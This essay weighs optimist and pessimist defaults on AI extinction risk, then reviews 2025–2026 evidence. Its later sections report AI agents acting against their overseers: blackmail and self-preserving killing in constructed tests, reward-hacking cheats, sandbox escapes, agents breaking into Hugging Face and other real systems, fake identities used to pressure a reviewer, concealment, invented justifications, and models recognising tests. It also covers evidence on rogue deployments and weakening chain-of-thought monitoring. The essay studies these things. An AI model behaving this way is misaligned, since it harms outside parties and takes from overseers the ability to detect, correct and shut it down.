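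Both groups accepted the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but it didn't help resolve their disagreement, because an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability, and they disagreed about the prior. A commenter on the forum post *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* remarked that the sovereign is whoever gets to choose the baseline and decide who bears the burden of proof.

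The charge is that each side has assumed what it needed to show. This is partly true of both, but "default" has several meanings, and a person can be entitled to treat a view as the default in one sense but not another.

### Airliners and first drafts of software

Default-success reasoning assumes that things go well unless several specific failures all occur. This is the right way to think about a modern airliner, because a crash usually takes several problems at once, such as bad weather, a garbled radio message and a pilot who skips part of a checklist. Any one of these would probably cause no more than a delay.

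Default-failure reasoning assumes that things go badly unless several specific safeguards all work. This reasoning fits a new computer program, which usually fails the first time anyone runs it. Fixing the first bug rarely helps much, because the second can crash the program by itself. First launches of new rockets are similar.

Neither habit is a mistake in itself, and a technology can move from one category to the other, as aviation did over several decades. Computer security has been much harder to move, because attackers search for whichever flaw the defenders have missed. An optimist who compares AI to aviation is therefore assuming that developers will have many chances to learn. A pessimist can reply that a misaligned agent would behave more like an attacker searching for flaws than like the bad weather that aircraft face.

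In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant with the alias Teshi said that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the events that extinction requires and get a low chance of extinction, while concerned participants multiply the probabilities of the events that survival requires and get a low chance of survival. Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other group was about the long chain of things that would have to go wrong.

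### Eight coin tosses

Suppose that disaster requires four things: developers build an agent able to take over, it has the wrong goal, nobody notices in time, and nobody can stop it. Someone with no idea how likely these are might give each a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of disaster is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Suppose instead that survival requires four things: researchers find a way to give agents the intended goals, every leading company uses it, governments stop the careless developers, and the method keeps working as agents improve. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of survival is 6.25%, so the chance of disaster is 93.75%.

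The person knew nothing about any of the eight items, but their answer is 6% or 94% depending on which four they considered.

A coherent forecaster can't accept both results, because the chances of disaster and survival must add up to 100% and these add up to 12.5%. If both lists are accurate, each outcome has at most a 50% chance, because it can't be more likely than any single step or safeguard it requires. The two chances must add up to 100%, so each must be exactly 50%. That is possible only if the four steps to disaster either all happen or none do, so the steps can't be independent.

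After seeing this, most people would change some of the eight 50% estimates or decide that one of the lists is wrong. But much of the gap comes from treating the items as independent. If an agent is capable enough to take over and has the wrong goal, it is probably also good at hiding, and an agent that nobody noticed in time is hard to stop. Giving the four steps probabilities of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, raises the chance of disaster from 6% to 25%. The safeguards are related too, since a world that solves one of these problems is probably competent enough to solve the next. Giving them the same four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier safeguards have worked, lowers the chance of disaster on that list from 94% to 75%.

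Yudkowsky and others at MIRI call the failure to make this adjustment the multiple-stage fallacy. They usually accuse optimists of it, but people can commit it just as easily when they list what survival requires.

The rest of the gap comes from what the lists leave out. A list of four steps to disaster describes one route, and there may be others. Ten independent routes with a 6.25% chance each would give a 48% chance that at least one leads to disaster. But there may also be ten ways to survive, and the same calculation would then give a 48% chance of survival. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the EA Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe, with a 2022 model by Nate Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough. The two models are compatible in principle, because Carlsmith's six conditions could together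 be one item on a list like Soares's.

A chain of steps doesn't have to give a low probability, either. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares made a quick estimate with three conditions that all had to hold and arrived at 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. That result requires an average probability of about 92% per condition. Soares thought 77% was slightly too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy, but he attributed most of his difference from Carlsmith to real disagreement about AI.

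### Starting from destruction

Most writers tell a story of how AI might destroy humanity, which critics then call speculative. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set out to reverse the usual default by asking how humanity might survive, and say openly that this puts the burden of proof on sceptics. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh welcomes the change, noting that debates usually assume survival and then consider what might end it.

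They describe four ways to survive:

- scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- powerful AI systems have goals that lead them to leave humanity alone;
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that don't.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four of these fail. Humanity counts as "destroyed" here if, within a few thousand years, it goes extinct, its population falls drastically and lastingly, or people lose the ability to make meaningful choices.

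| Chance that each way works, if the earlier ones have failed | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues begin by asking sceptics to justify survival, but their calculation takes the form sceptics prefer, in which disaster requires several failures in a row. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of failing gets a 6.25% chance of disaster, even if they began by presuming survival. Who has to argue first affects the probability only if the arguments that follow change the estimates for the layers.

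They do argue about the inputs. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, which makes a scientific plateau less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each want the benefits. AI systems may compete with people for resources, and may have reason to resist human plans to control them. Oversight relies on people and shutdown switches that sometimes fail. These are reasons to doubt that any one way of surviving is certain, but they don't show that each is unlikely. The conclusion is only that the risk is significant.

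One argument in the paper sets a requirement that is easier to meet than it sounds. If scientific obstacles and bans together have at most a 50% chance of saving us, then keeping the risk below 5% requires at least 90% confidence that good goals or oversight will save us. (The percentages are only examples.) Two layers of protection are enough to justify that confidence if the first works 69% of the time and the second works in 69% of the cases where the first fails.

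The long period matters more because small yearly risks add up. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 7% by 2100 and 86% over 2,000 years, so a technology can look safe to one generation and still be very likely to end in disaster. If the risk halves every decade, however, the total never reaches 2%. Cappelen and colleagues expect new AI abilities to keep outpacing the safety methods of the time, which would stop the risk from falling steadily. Their argument supports expecting failure in the long run much more than it supports expecting disaster this century, and a critic could dispute it by showing that safety work keeps up.

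Vredenburgh points out that the model overlooks how AI that never becomes extremely powerful could still weaken many institutions at once, much as banks can become fragile together before a financial crisis. The scientific plateau would then not be enough to save us, and the chance of destruction would be higher than the multiplication gives.

### Why ignorance doesn't choose a side

People sometimes try to avoid choosing a default by claiming to know nothing. In the discussion of *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident*, a commenter said that we can't predict what happens once AI transforms the world, so survival should get no special treatment and 50/50 makes sense. Another replied with a deliberately bad argument of the same kind. If we can't predict what happens, then every number of survivors is equally likely, from zero to the population of an intergalactic civilisation, so the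 chance that nobody survives is almost zero.

Both are meant to assume nothing. The first divides the future into two outcomes and the second into trillions, and each gives every outcome the same weight. Less obviously silly divisions have the same problem. In the 2023 study, sceptics argued that an AI system could have an enormous range of goals, few of which would benefit from wiping out humanity. Concerned participants replied that most goals would benefit, because people use resources and might interfere. Hostility looks rare if goals are classified by what they are about, but it can look common if they are classified by what an agent would need to do to achieve them. The latter classification is more relevant to what an agent would do, but it assumes the instrumental convergence argument, which sceptics don't accept as a forecast.

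Time can be divided too. A sceptic commenting on *The basic argument for AI safety* in January 2026 started from the idea that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any particular decade must be very small. That would be reasonable for someone who didn't know the current decade, but what AI systems can already do is a reason to give the 2020s a higher chance than the 1820s.

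*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, rejects any use of past cases to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. The essay mainly criticizes alarming forecasts, but its argument also removes the support for very low ones. If we can't estimate the odds of losing control of a superintelligence from the extinction of other species or the industrial revolution, we can't estimate them from a list of harmless inventions either.

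### Three meanings of "default"

Much of the quarrel persists because people use "default" for:

- a starting probability, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe before considering arguments about AI agents;
- a rule about who must argue first, and who wins if nobody argues well;
- a choice of what to do while the matter is uncertain.

Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution without assuming that most defendants are innocent. A judge might believe that most are guilty and still support the rule, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of courts with hospital emergency rooms. Doctors there try hard not to miss a heart attack and accept a great many false alarms. They investigate chest pain without believing that every patient who has it is having a heart attack.

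Huw Price, also a philosopher, argues that people who want to set aside a risk of human extinction need a much stronger case than people who want to take it seriously, because wrongly dismissing the risk would do more harm. He was criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. He takes no position on how likely that doomsday is.

A low probability therefore doesn't settle what to do, and people with very different starting probabilities can still agree on how to respond. In the 2023 study, one sceptic told the other group that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high".

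Rob Bensinger of MIRI doesn't think AI should get major attention if a catastrophe is very unlikely, however bad it would be, because there are other dangers to worry about. So anyone deciding whether to act needs a rough estimate of the probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* calls for similar clarity from philosophers who dismiss AI risk, because they seldom say whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore a risk that isn't.

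It is hard to say how low a risk is low enough. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Price suggests that AI should meet at least the standard of commercial aviation, which he estimates at one serious accident per 10 million flights. The median sceptic's final estimate of the risk from AI in 2023 was 0.12%, 12,000 times as high.

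The comparison is rough, since it sets decades of AI development beside a single flight and ignores what people would lose by not building AI. It also weakens Price's reply to the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything that someone claims could kill everyone. He replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. That is a good answer to someone who puts the risk at 1%, but the least worried sceptic put it at one in a million, which is tiny and still ten times higher than Price's standard allows. His principle makes a strong case for studying the risk but a weaker one for any particular restriction.

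The precautionary principle doesn't settle which view should be the default either. It roughly says to avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Vredenburgh explains that what it recommends depends on how many decisions one considers together. If each of 100 new AI systems carries a 0.1% risk, each release looks worth the risk for its benefits, but the whole series carries a risk of nearly 10%. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess each release separately or the series as a whole.

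Even "carry on as we are" is ambiguous as a default action. A company can say it means building the next system, because that is what the company has been doing, while an outsider can say it means not adding a new and more capable kind of agent to the world.

### How the two sides defend their starting points

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is unusually direct in defending the optimistic default in *Success without dignity*. He imagines that the field working on misaligned AI hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. Even then, he thinks people might avoid an AI takeover by luck, and that "luck could be enough" should be the strong default, with the burden of proof on those who deny it.

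Karnofsky claims only that the chance of avoiding takeover is above 10%, because takeover is a fairly specific event and his assumptions about the future don't rule out much. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 85% can agree with all of this. In the same essay he writes that danger is likely "by default" if developers train AI in the ordinary way. He is arguing against people who are certain of doom, and they do bear the burden of proof, because a claim of near certainty needs more support than a claim that several outcomes are possible.

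Karnofsky adds that successful projects, including the eradication of smallpox, often look terrible up close, and that a bed net full of holes may still keep out some mosquitoes. He considers three common reasons for thinking his picture hopeless: AI could become far more capable than its supervisors very quickly, even human-level AI may have ambitious goals of its own, and a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He finds each less than 50% likely. How reassuring this is depends on how they combine. If each had a 40% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all three are true would be about 6%, but the chance that at least one is true would be about 78%. If any one of them were fatal, the chance of survival would be about 22%, which is bad but still consistent with what he claimed.

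One reader accepted that the burden was on the pessimists but thought the default much weaker than Karnofsky did. This reader wrote that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the long-term consequences. Social media companies made few efforts to anticipate how they might harm society, and the food industry did little about obesity. On this view, people have never really been in control of technological progress, so for AI to turn out well they must become much better at coordinating, as well as avoid a catastrophe.

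The reply is a good objection to the idea that developers will foresee the problems. It is a weaker objection to the technology prior, because most of the good record comes from people who didn't foresee problems and fixed them afterwards. Lack of foresight is a reason to expect disaster only if later correction is likely to fail, and showing that requires an argument about agents. The examples also involve lasting social harm, not loss of control, so they raise the probability of social harm more than that of loss of control.

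Bensinger thinks many machine-learning researchers act as if everything will go well and nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence to the contrary, even though this isn't their considered view. He cites a mid-2022 survey in which 48% of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. If those answers were sincere, a low starting probability doesn't easily explain the researchers' calm.

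A commenter doubted that the respondents meant the probabilities they gave. Only about 17% of those approached had responded, and a person who distrusts long abstract arguments may write down a number when asked without believing it in any stable way. That is plausible and weakens the accusation of hypocrisy, but it doesn't answer the complaint about waiting, because someone without a settled probability isn't entitled to act as though it were zero.

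Bensinger borrows Yudkowsky's 2001 example of what caution requires. A cautious accountant planning a toll bridge assumes that half the expected number of drivers will pay. A cautious engineer assumes that ten times the expected number will cross, mostly in heavy lorries. Predicting modest effects from AI is cautious in the accountant's sense, and it can lead people to build recklessly.

Pessimists also argue that uncertainty is no reason to expect a good outcome. If a company's head of security says its network is probably insecure, replying that nobody fully understands the network is no comfort, because that ignorance makes a breach more likely. *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* gives the optimist's version, comparing the future of AI to a hungry tiger entering a room with four people in it. There are too many unknowns to predict what will happen, so putting the chance of doom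 above 50% seems overconfident.

Uncertainty is bad news when a good outcome requires precision, as in landing a small plane in unknown wind, but good news when a bad outcome does, as when a distant shooter who can't judge the wind is aiming at you. The security example works because we already know that attackers need only one flaw. For AI, the pessimist must first show that good outcomes are the ones that require precision, and the remark about uncertainty doesn't establish this. It does refute the view that doubts about a gloomy model must always make the future look brighter.

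### Where the charge holds

Optimists treat their view as the default when they demand proof that AI is an exception and offer no further argument. Their default has more support than most, because the good record of past technologies justifies a low starting probability that an ordinary invention will cause extinction. But the record doesn't by itself justify the same probability for agents more capable than their makers. The charge doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor's main essay, which bases its case for continued human control on specific safeguards, or to sceptics who give reasons for expecting the world to change slowly. It applies most strongly to people who conclude that nothing needs doing because AI will probably be fine, since the record doesn't show how much risk is acceptable.

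Pessimists treat their own view as the default when they ask for proof that a superintelligence would spare us and, without that proof, predict that it wouldn't. Being unable to describe a reliable route to survival is weak evidence that we won't survive, because people in 1945 couldn't have described how the world would get through the next eighty years without a nuclear war. MIRI has argued for its default with its claims about training, power and the lack of a second chance. Someone who accepts those claims is right to treat survival as what needs explaining. But those claims are disputed, so MIRI can't also use the default as a reason to accept them.

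The pessimists have the better case on what to do while the question is open, at least for cheap measures such as research and testing, which are worth having whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 25%. A worldwide ban would cost enough that the difference between those two probabilities matters, so anyone who proposes one has to defend an estimate of the probability as well as the principle of taking precautions.

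## What observations should shift the weight

An estimate of the risk from misaligned agents should change with how AI agents behave, and in 2025 and 2026 they often behaved in ways their developers had not intended. Two hypotheses help sort this evidence. On the ordinary-defect hypothesis, AI agents have faults like those of any new product, which developers find and fix. On the persistent-goal hypothesis, capable agents acquire goals that nobody intended and keep them even when correction improves their behaviour.

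An observation should shift the weight only if it was more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. Both hypotheses predict some misbehaviour, so a report of it doesn't by itself favour either one. The most useful details are usually what the agent was trying to achieve, whether the fault came back after a fix, and whether the fix worked in situations it hadn't covered. The strengths suggested below are rough judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

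The truth could also lie between the two hypotheses. An agent might have no ambition beyond its task but still tend to finish it regardless of the consequences, and training might reduce this habit without ever quite removing it. Such a habit could do a lot of damage, but people could keep learning from the failures, so it is closer to an ordinary defect.

### Why a clean test result is weak evidence

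Suppose a misaligned agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves whenever it doesn't, while an agent with the intended goal always behaves well. If the misaligned agent recognises half of its tests, its chance of passing 20 in a row is about one in a million, so 20 clean results would practically rule it out. If it recognises 99% of them, its chance of passing all 20 is 82%, and 20 clean results would lower a 10% estimate of the probability of misalignment only to about 8%.

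Models recognise tests, sometimes without saying so. Failure First, summarising Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate of this unspoken awareness at about 29%. That is far below 99%, but it excludes cases in which the model mentioned the test, and more capable models will probably recognise more tests.

Clean results have also failed to predict later behaviour. Anthropic says its audits before release did not indicate how badly a later model, Claude Mythos 5, would behave in a real incident in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared only after a 24-hour review, once Anthropic's staff were using the model.

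Neither case shows that a model was hiding anything. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no permitted solution, so its tests may have missed the relevant situation. Incomplete tests and a model that hides its behaviour can both produce clean results followed by a bad surprise. The surprise is barely evidence for one explanation over the other, but it is a good reason to give the next clean result less weight.

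### Misbehaviour in constructed tests

Some of the best-known evidence comes from scenarios that researchers built to put a model under pressure. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in one such test, and in another test, models from several companies chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Harmful action by a model working as an agent is called agentic misalignment. These results are alarming, but researchers who try enough scenarios will probably find one that produces bad behaviour on either hypothesis. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations when it assessed the leading companies' models. For this kind of evidence, a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1 in favour of persistent goals seems right.

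Emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour that spreads well beyond what training taught, is more informative. *Anthropic's Own Research Shows How AI Learns to Lie and Sabotage* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports on an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage, which nobody had taught it. It misbehaved in 34% to 70% of agentic tests, compared with under 1% for the baseline models.

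The persistent-goal hypothesis requires that training can produce broad dispositions by accident, whereas the ordinary-defect hypothesis could be true either way. The result therefore favours persistent goals by a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2. The ratio would be higher, but the researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating themselves, and preventing the cheating also prevented the broad dispositions.

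AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution because models increasingly recognise evaluations and the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad results as important evidence despite the common objection that the model knew the situation was fake. They recreated a real incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies'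 models. A model's claim that a situation is simulated is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a real one.

### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic compared eight of its models in two kinds of simulation. The first was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. The second used coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

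| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox results look like a defect that developers are fixing, but the hacking results don't. On hacking, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, the comparison Anthropic stresses, but worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The rates are also hard to interpret, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the newest models did serious harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

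OpenAI's record worsened between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of real coding tasks taken from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, much more often than GPT-5.5 did. METR found that the model broke the rules of its tests more than any other public model METR had evaluated.

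The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the rate was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. If current methods made this kind of fault unavoidable, the companies' results would probably be closer together. The spread suggests that developers' choices make a large difference, which favours the ordinary-defect hypothesis. But a model could cheat less because it has learned to tell when it is being tested, so the evidence on trends should favour that hypothesis by a ratio of no more than about 2.

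Failures can also become rarer while the danger rises. The central puzzle in Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* is that Anthropic described Mythos Preview both as its best-aligned model on every measure and as the one posing the greatest alignment risk. Anthropic's explanation was that the model's failures were rare but extremely capable and reckless. If failures become ten times rarer and each does a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage rises tenfold.

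### Whether corrections work in new situations

Developers can correct a model only in the situations they think of, so it matters whether a correction also works elsewhere. In the cheating experiment, after standard safety training with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Intelligibberish interprets this as the model learning when to hide its misalignment. A more mundane explanation is that training on conversations taught it only how to behave in conversations. The result was perhaps twice as probable under the persistent-goal hypothesis as otherwise, but it would be much stronger evidence if broader training had also failed.

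Broader training seems to have worked better. Anthropic had built exercises in which a task was impossible for a legitimate reason and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. It left these out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. To measure the exercises' effect, researchers started from the same half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave one copy more of them. They then scored each version from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning, which here means finding excuses to do something forbidden.

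The half-trained version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the copy given extra exercises about 2.8. The test scenarios weren't part of the training, so the correction carried over to some extent. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had declined across its models before anyone was tracking it closely. Both findings fit the ordinary-defect hypothesis, and together they roughly offset the evidence from the cheating experiment.

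A flaw in ordinary training tasks can also lead to a serious attack in a different setting, which gives developers a cause they can address. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

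Replaying a real incident gave a less encouraging result. An internal Anthropic model had broken into an outside party's system, identified its next target as a real company, and stopped. When researchers re-ran the model from that moment, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time, and every other model under 1%. The original model's decision to stop had mostly been luck, and later improvements had done little to make that outcome more likely.

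### Evidence from inside the models

The most direct way to choose between the hypotheses would be to find a goal represented inside a model and check whether it persists after correction, but nobody has a method reliable enough to do this. Anthropic has tried to check its models' stated reasons against their internal activity, using a technique that describes that activity in words.

Researchers asked the internal model 300 times whether it would continue the task if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no 225 times, but in 210 of those answers it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target wasn't real. In 10 of the 210, the technique found a stable sign that the model was making up a justification. It found no reliable sign of this in the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

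Ten cases out of 210 are limited evidence, and Anthropic describes the internal evidence as weak. The cases mainly suggest that a model's explanation of its behaviour can be wrong, which makes every other observation harder to interpret. They hardly bear on whether the model has a lasting goal, because a model with no goal beyond its current task would also have reasons to rationalise. A ratio close to 1 therefore seems right.

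### Real incidents and how people handled them

By May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from the leading companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. More serious incidents came to light that summer. The main cases all had real victims, although they happened during tests of hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

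In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to their test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned with the assigned tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that the causes OpenAI identified include cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and agents adopting goals from one another.

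Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents involving four models. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, couldn't, and eventually broke into someone else's system.

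AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

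These incidents support one step of the theoretical argument for misalignment. The agents sought passwords, access and in one case money because these helped with the task, as the instrumental convergence argument predicts. The incidents also undermine the hope that agents with badly specified objectives will be useless rather than dangerous. But they don't show agents holding on to power for later. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its cases, and METR knows of no agent that took egregious action to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario.

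An experiment with Opus 4.7 also points to an ordinary defect. When researchers replayed its attack, the model acted against the real company's site in about 69% of runs. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%), but a notice on the site that access was forbidden cut it to 23%, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero. The model seems to have been wrong about what it was allowed to do.

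Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Hints that the setting was real barely changed its behaviour, and only unambiguous evidence did. Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment in its own incidents, but in AISI's tests, an agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless after someone challenged it. Some of AISI's agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

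Together, the incidents favour ordinary defects over lasting goals as the explanation, by perhaps 2 to 1. The ratio can't be much larger, because a patient agent with a lasting goal would avoid behaviour that would put it on a list like this.

How people handled the incidents is separate evidence about whether they can notice and correct failures in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew in late May that models were reaching the open internet, and that after another alert on 27 June, staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Among the cases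 in Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the shortest delay before detection is several days.

OpenAI responded by pausing training and bringing in METR and another research organisation, Redwood, to analyse the key week. It also said it was expanding existing training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. Anthropic responded by giving METR wide access for an investigation. Still, Kai Chen, who runs alignment research at OpenAI, says in NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that this is not something "you can solve overnight". In September OpenAI paused training again after its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites.

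People therefore do correct problems, but slowly and after the harm has occurred. That was good enough for most earlier technologies, and it was good enough here because the agents could not have done anything irreversible on a large scale. Someone whose optimism depends on people catching problems early should be less confident than they were in 2025.

### The strongest crux from 2023

The adversarial collaboration's best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being switched off. In May 2026 METR published an assessment of whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR based the assessment on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on private information from the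 companies.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Whether this counts as a yes depends on how the question is interpreted. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results wondered whether the question meant copies that can restart one another, or an AI that can infiltrate secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. METR's finding comes close to a yes on the first, weaker reading, but the answer on the second is still no. In the summer's incidents, agents gained access to outside machines, but this doesn't show that an agent could resist a serious shutdown.

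The sceptics should already have moved somewhat. In 2023 the median sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 0.1%, gave a positive finding only a 1% chance, and expected to raise the estimate to 1% if it came. For those three numbers to fit together, the risk without the finding must be about 0.09%. Suppose that METR's report leads such a person to give a positive finding by 2030 a 50% chance. The estimate should then be

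0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.09% ≈ 0.55%

This is more than five times the original figure, although the question hasn't resolved. The three numbers are group medians, so they may not describe any one person. The median concerned participant expected to stay at 25% after a positive finding, so the same news gives that person almost no reason to change their estimate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a negative result would have reassured the concerned group, but that result now looks less likely.

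### Speed is a separate question

In 2023 the sceptics relied heavily on the expectation that the world would change slowly. Progress in AI capabilities has not been slow. AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and Zvi's October 2026 newsletter *AI #190* mentions OpenAI's release of solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Agents completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance jobs acceptably in 2025, and about a fifth a year later. METR found that agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

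These achievements are strong evidence against the expectation that capabilities would grow slowly, but they provide little evidence about a system's goals, since an obedient system and a misaligned one could produce the same proof. Faster progress does leave people less time to find and fix a fault before the next model arrives.

New evidence can also weaken confidence in a particular safeguard. METR thought monitoring was likely to work because the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which lets people read it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that in 2026, without writing out any reasoning, OpenAI's model can already do tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had forecast that models could do 7-minute tasks this way by 2028. This evidence should make people rely less on clean monitoring results,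 even though it contains no sign of a bad goal.

Adoption is harder to measure. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is a lot of paid use for a young product. But revenue doesn't show how many decisions people have handed over to agents, or whether people could take those decisions back. The sceptics could therefore still be right that society will be slow to give AI control, even if sales are very large.

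Governments have done less than companies. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but later said the US would not be "putting on brakes". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Some concerned forecasters lowered their risk estimates in 2023 because governments had begun to pay attention. By the same reasoning, they should raise them again if that attention doesn't lead to action.

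### Whether either side could be proved wrong

Weighing evidence assumes that both sides would accept some result as counting against them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that Yudkowsky and Soares would not. The three founded the company Mechanize, and critics had told them that their work would destroy the world. Barnett and his coauthors argue that a theory about what current training methods produce should make testable predictions about current systems. They add that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, but rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

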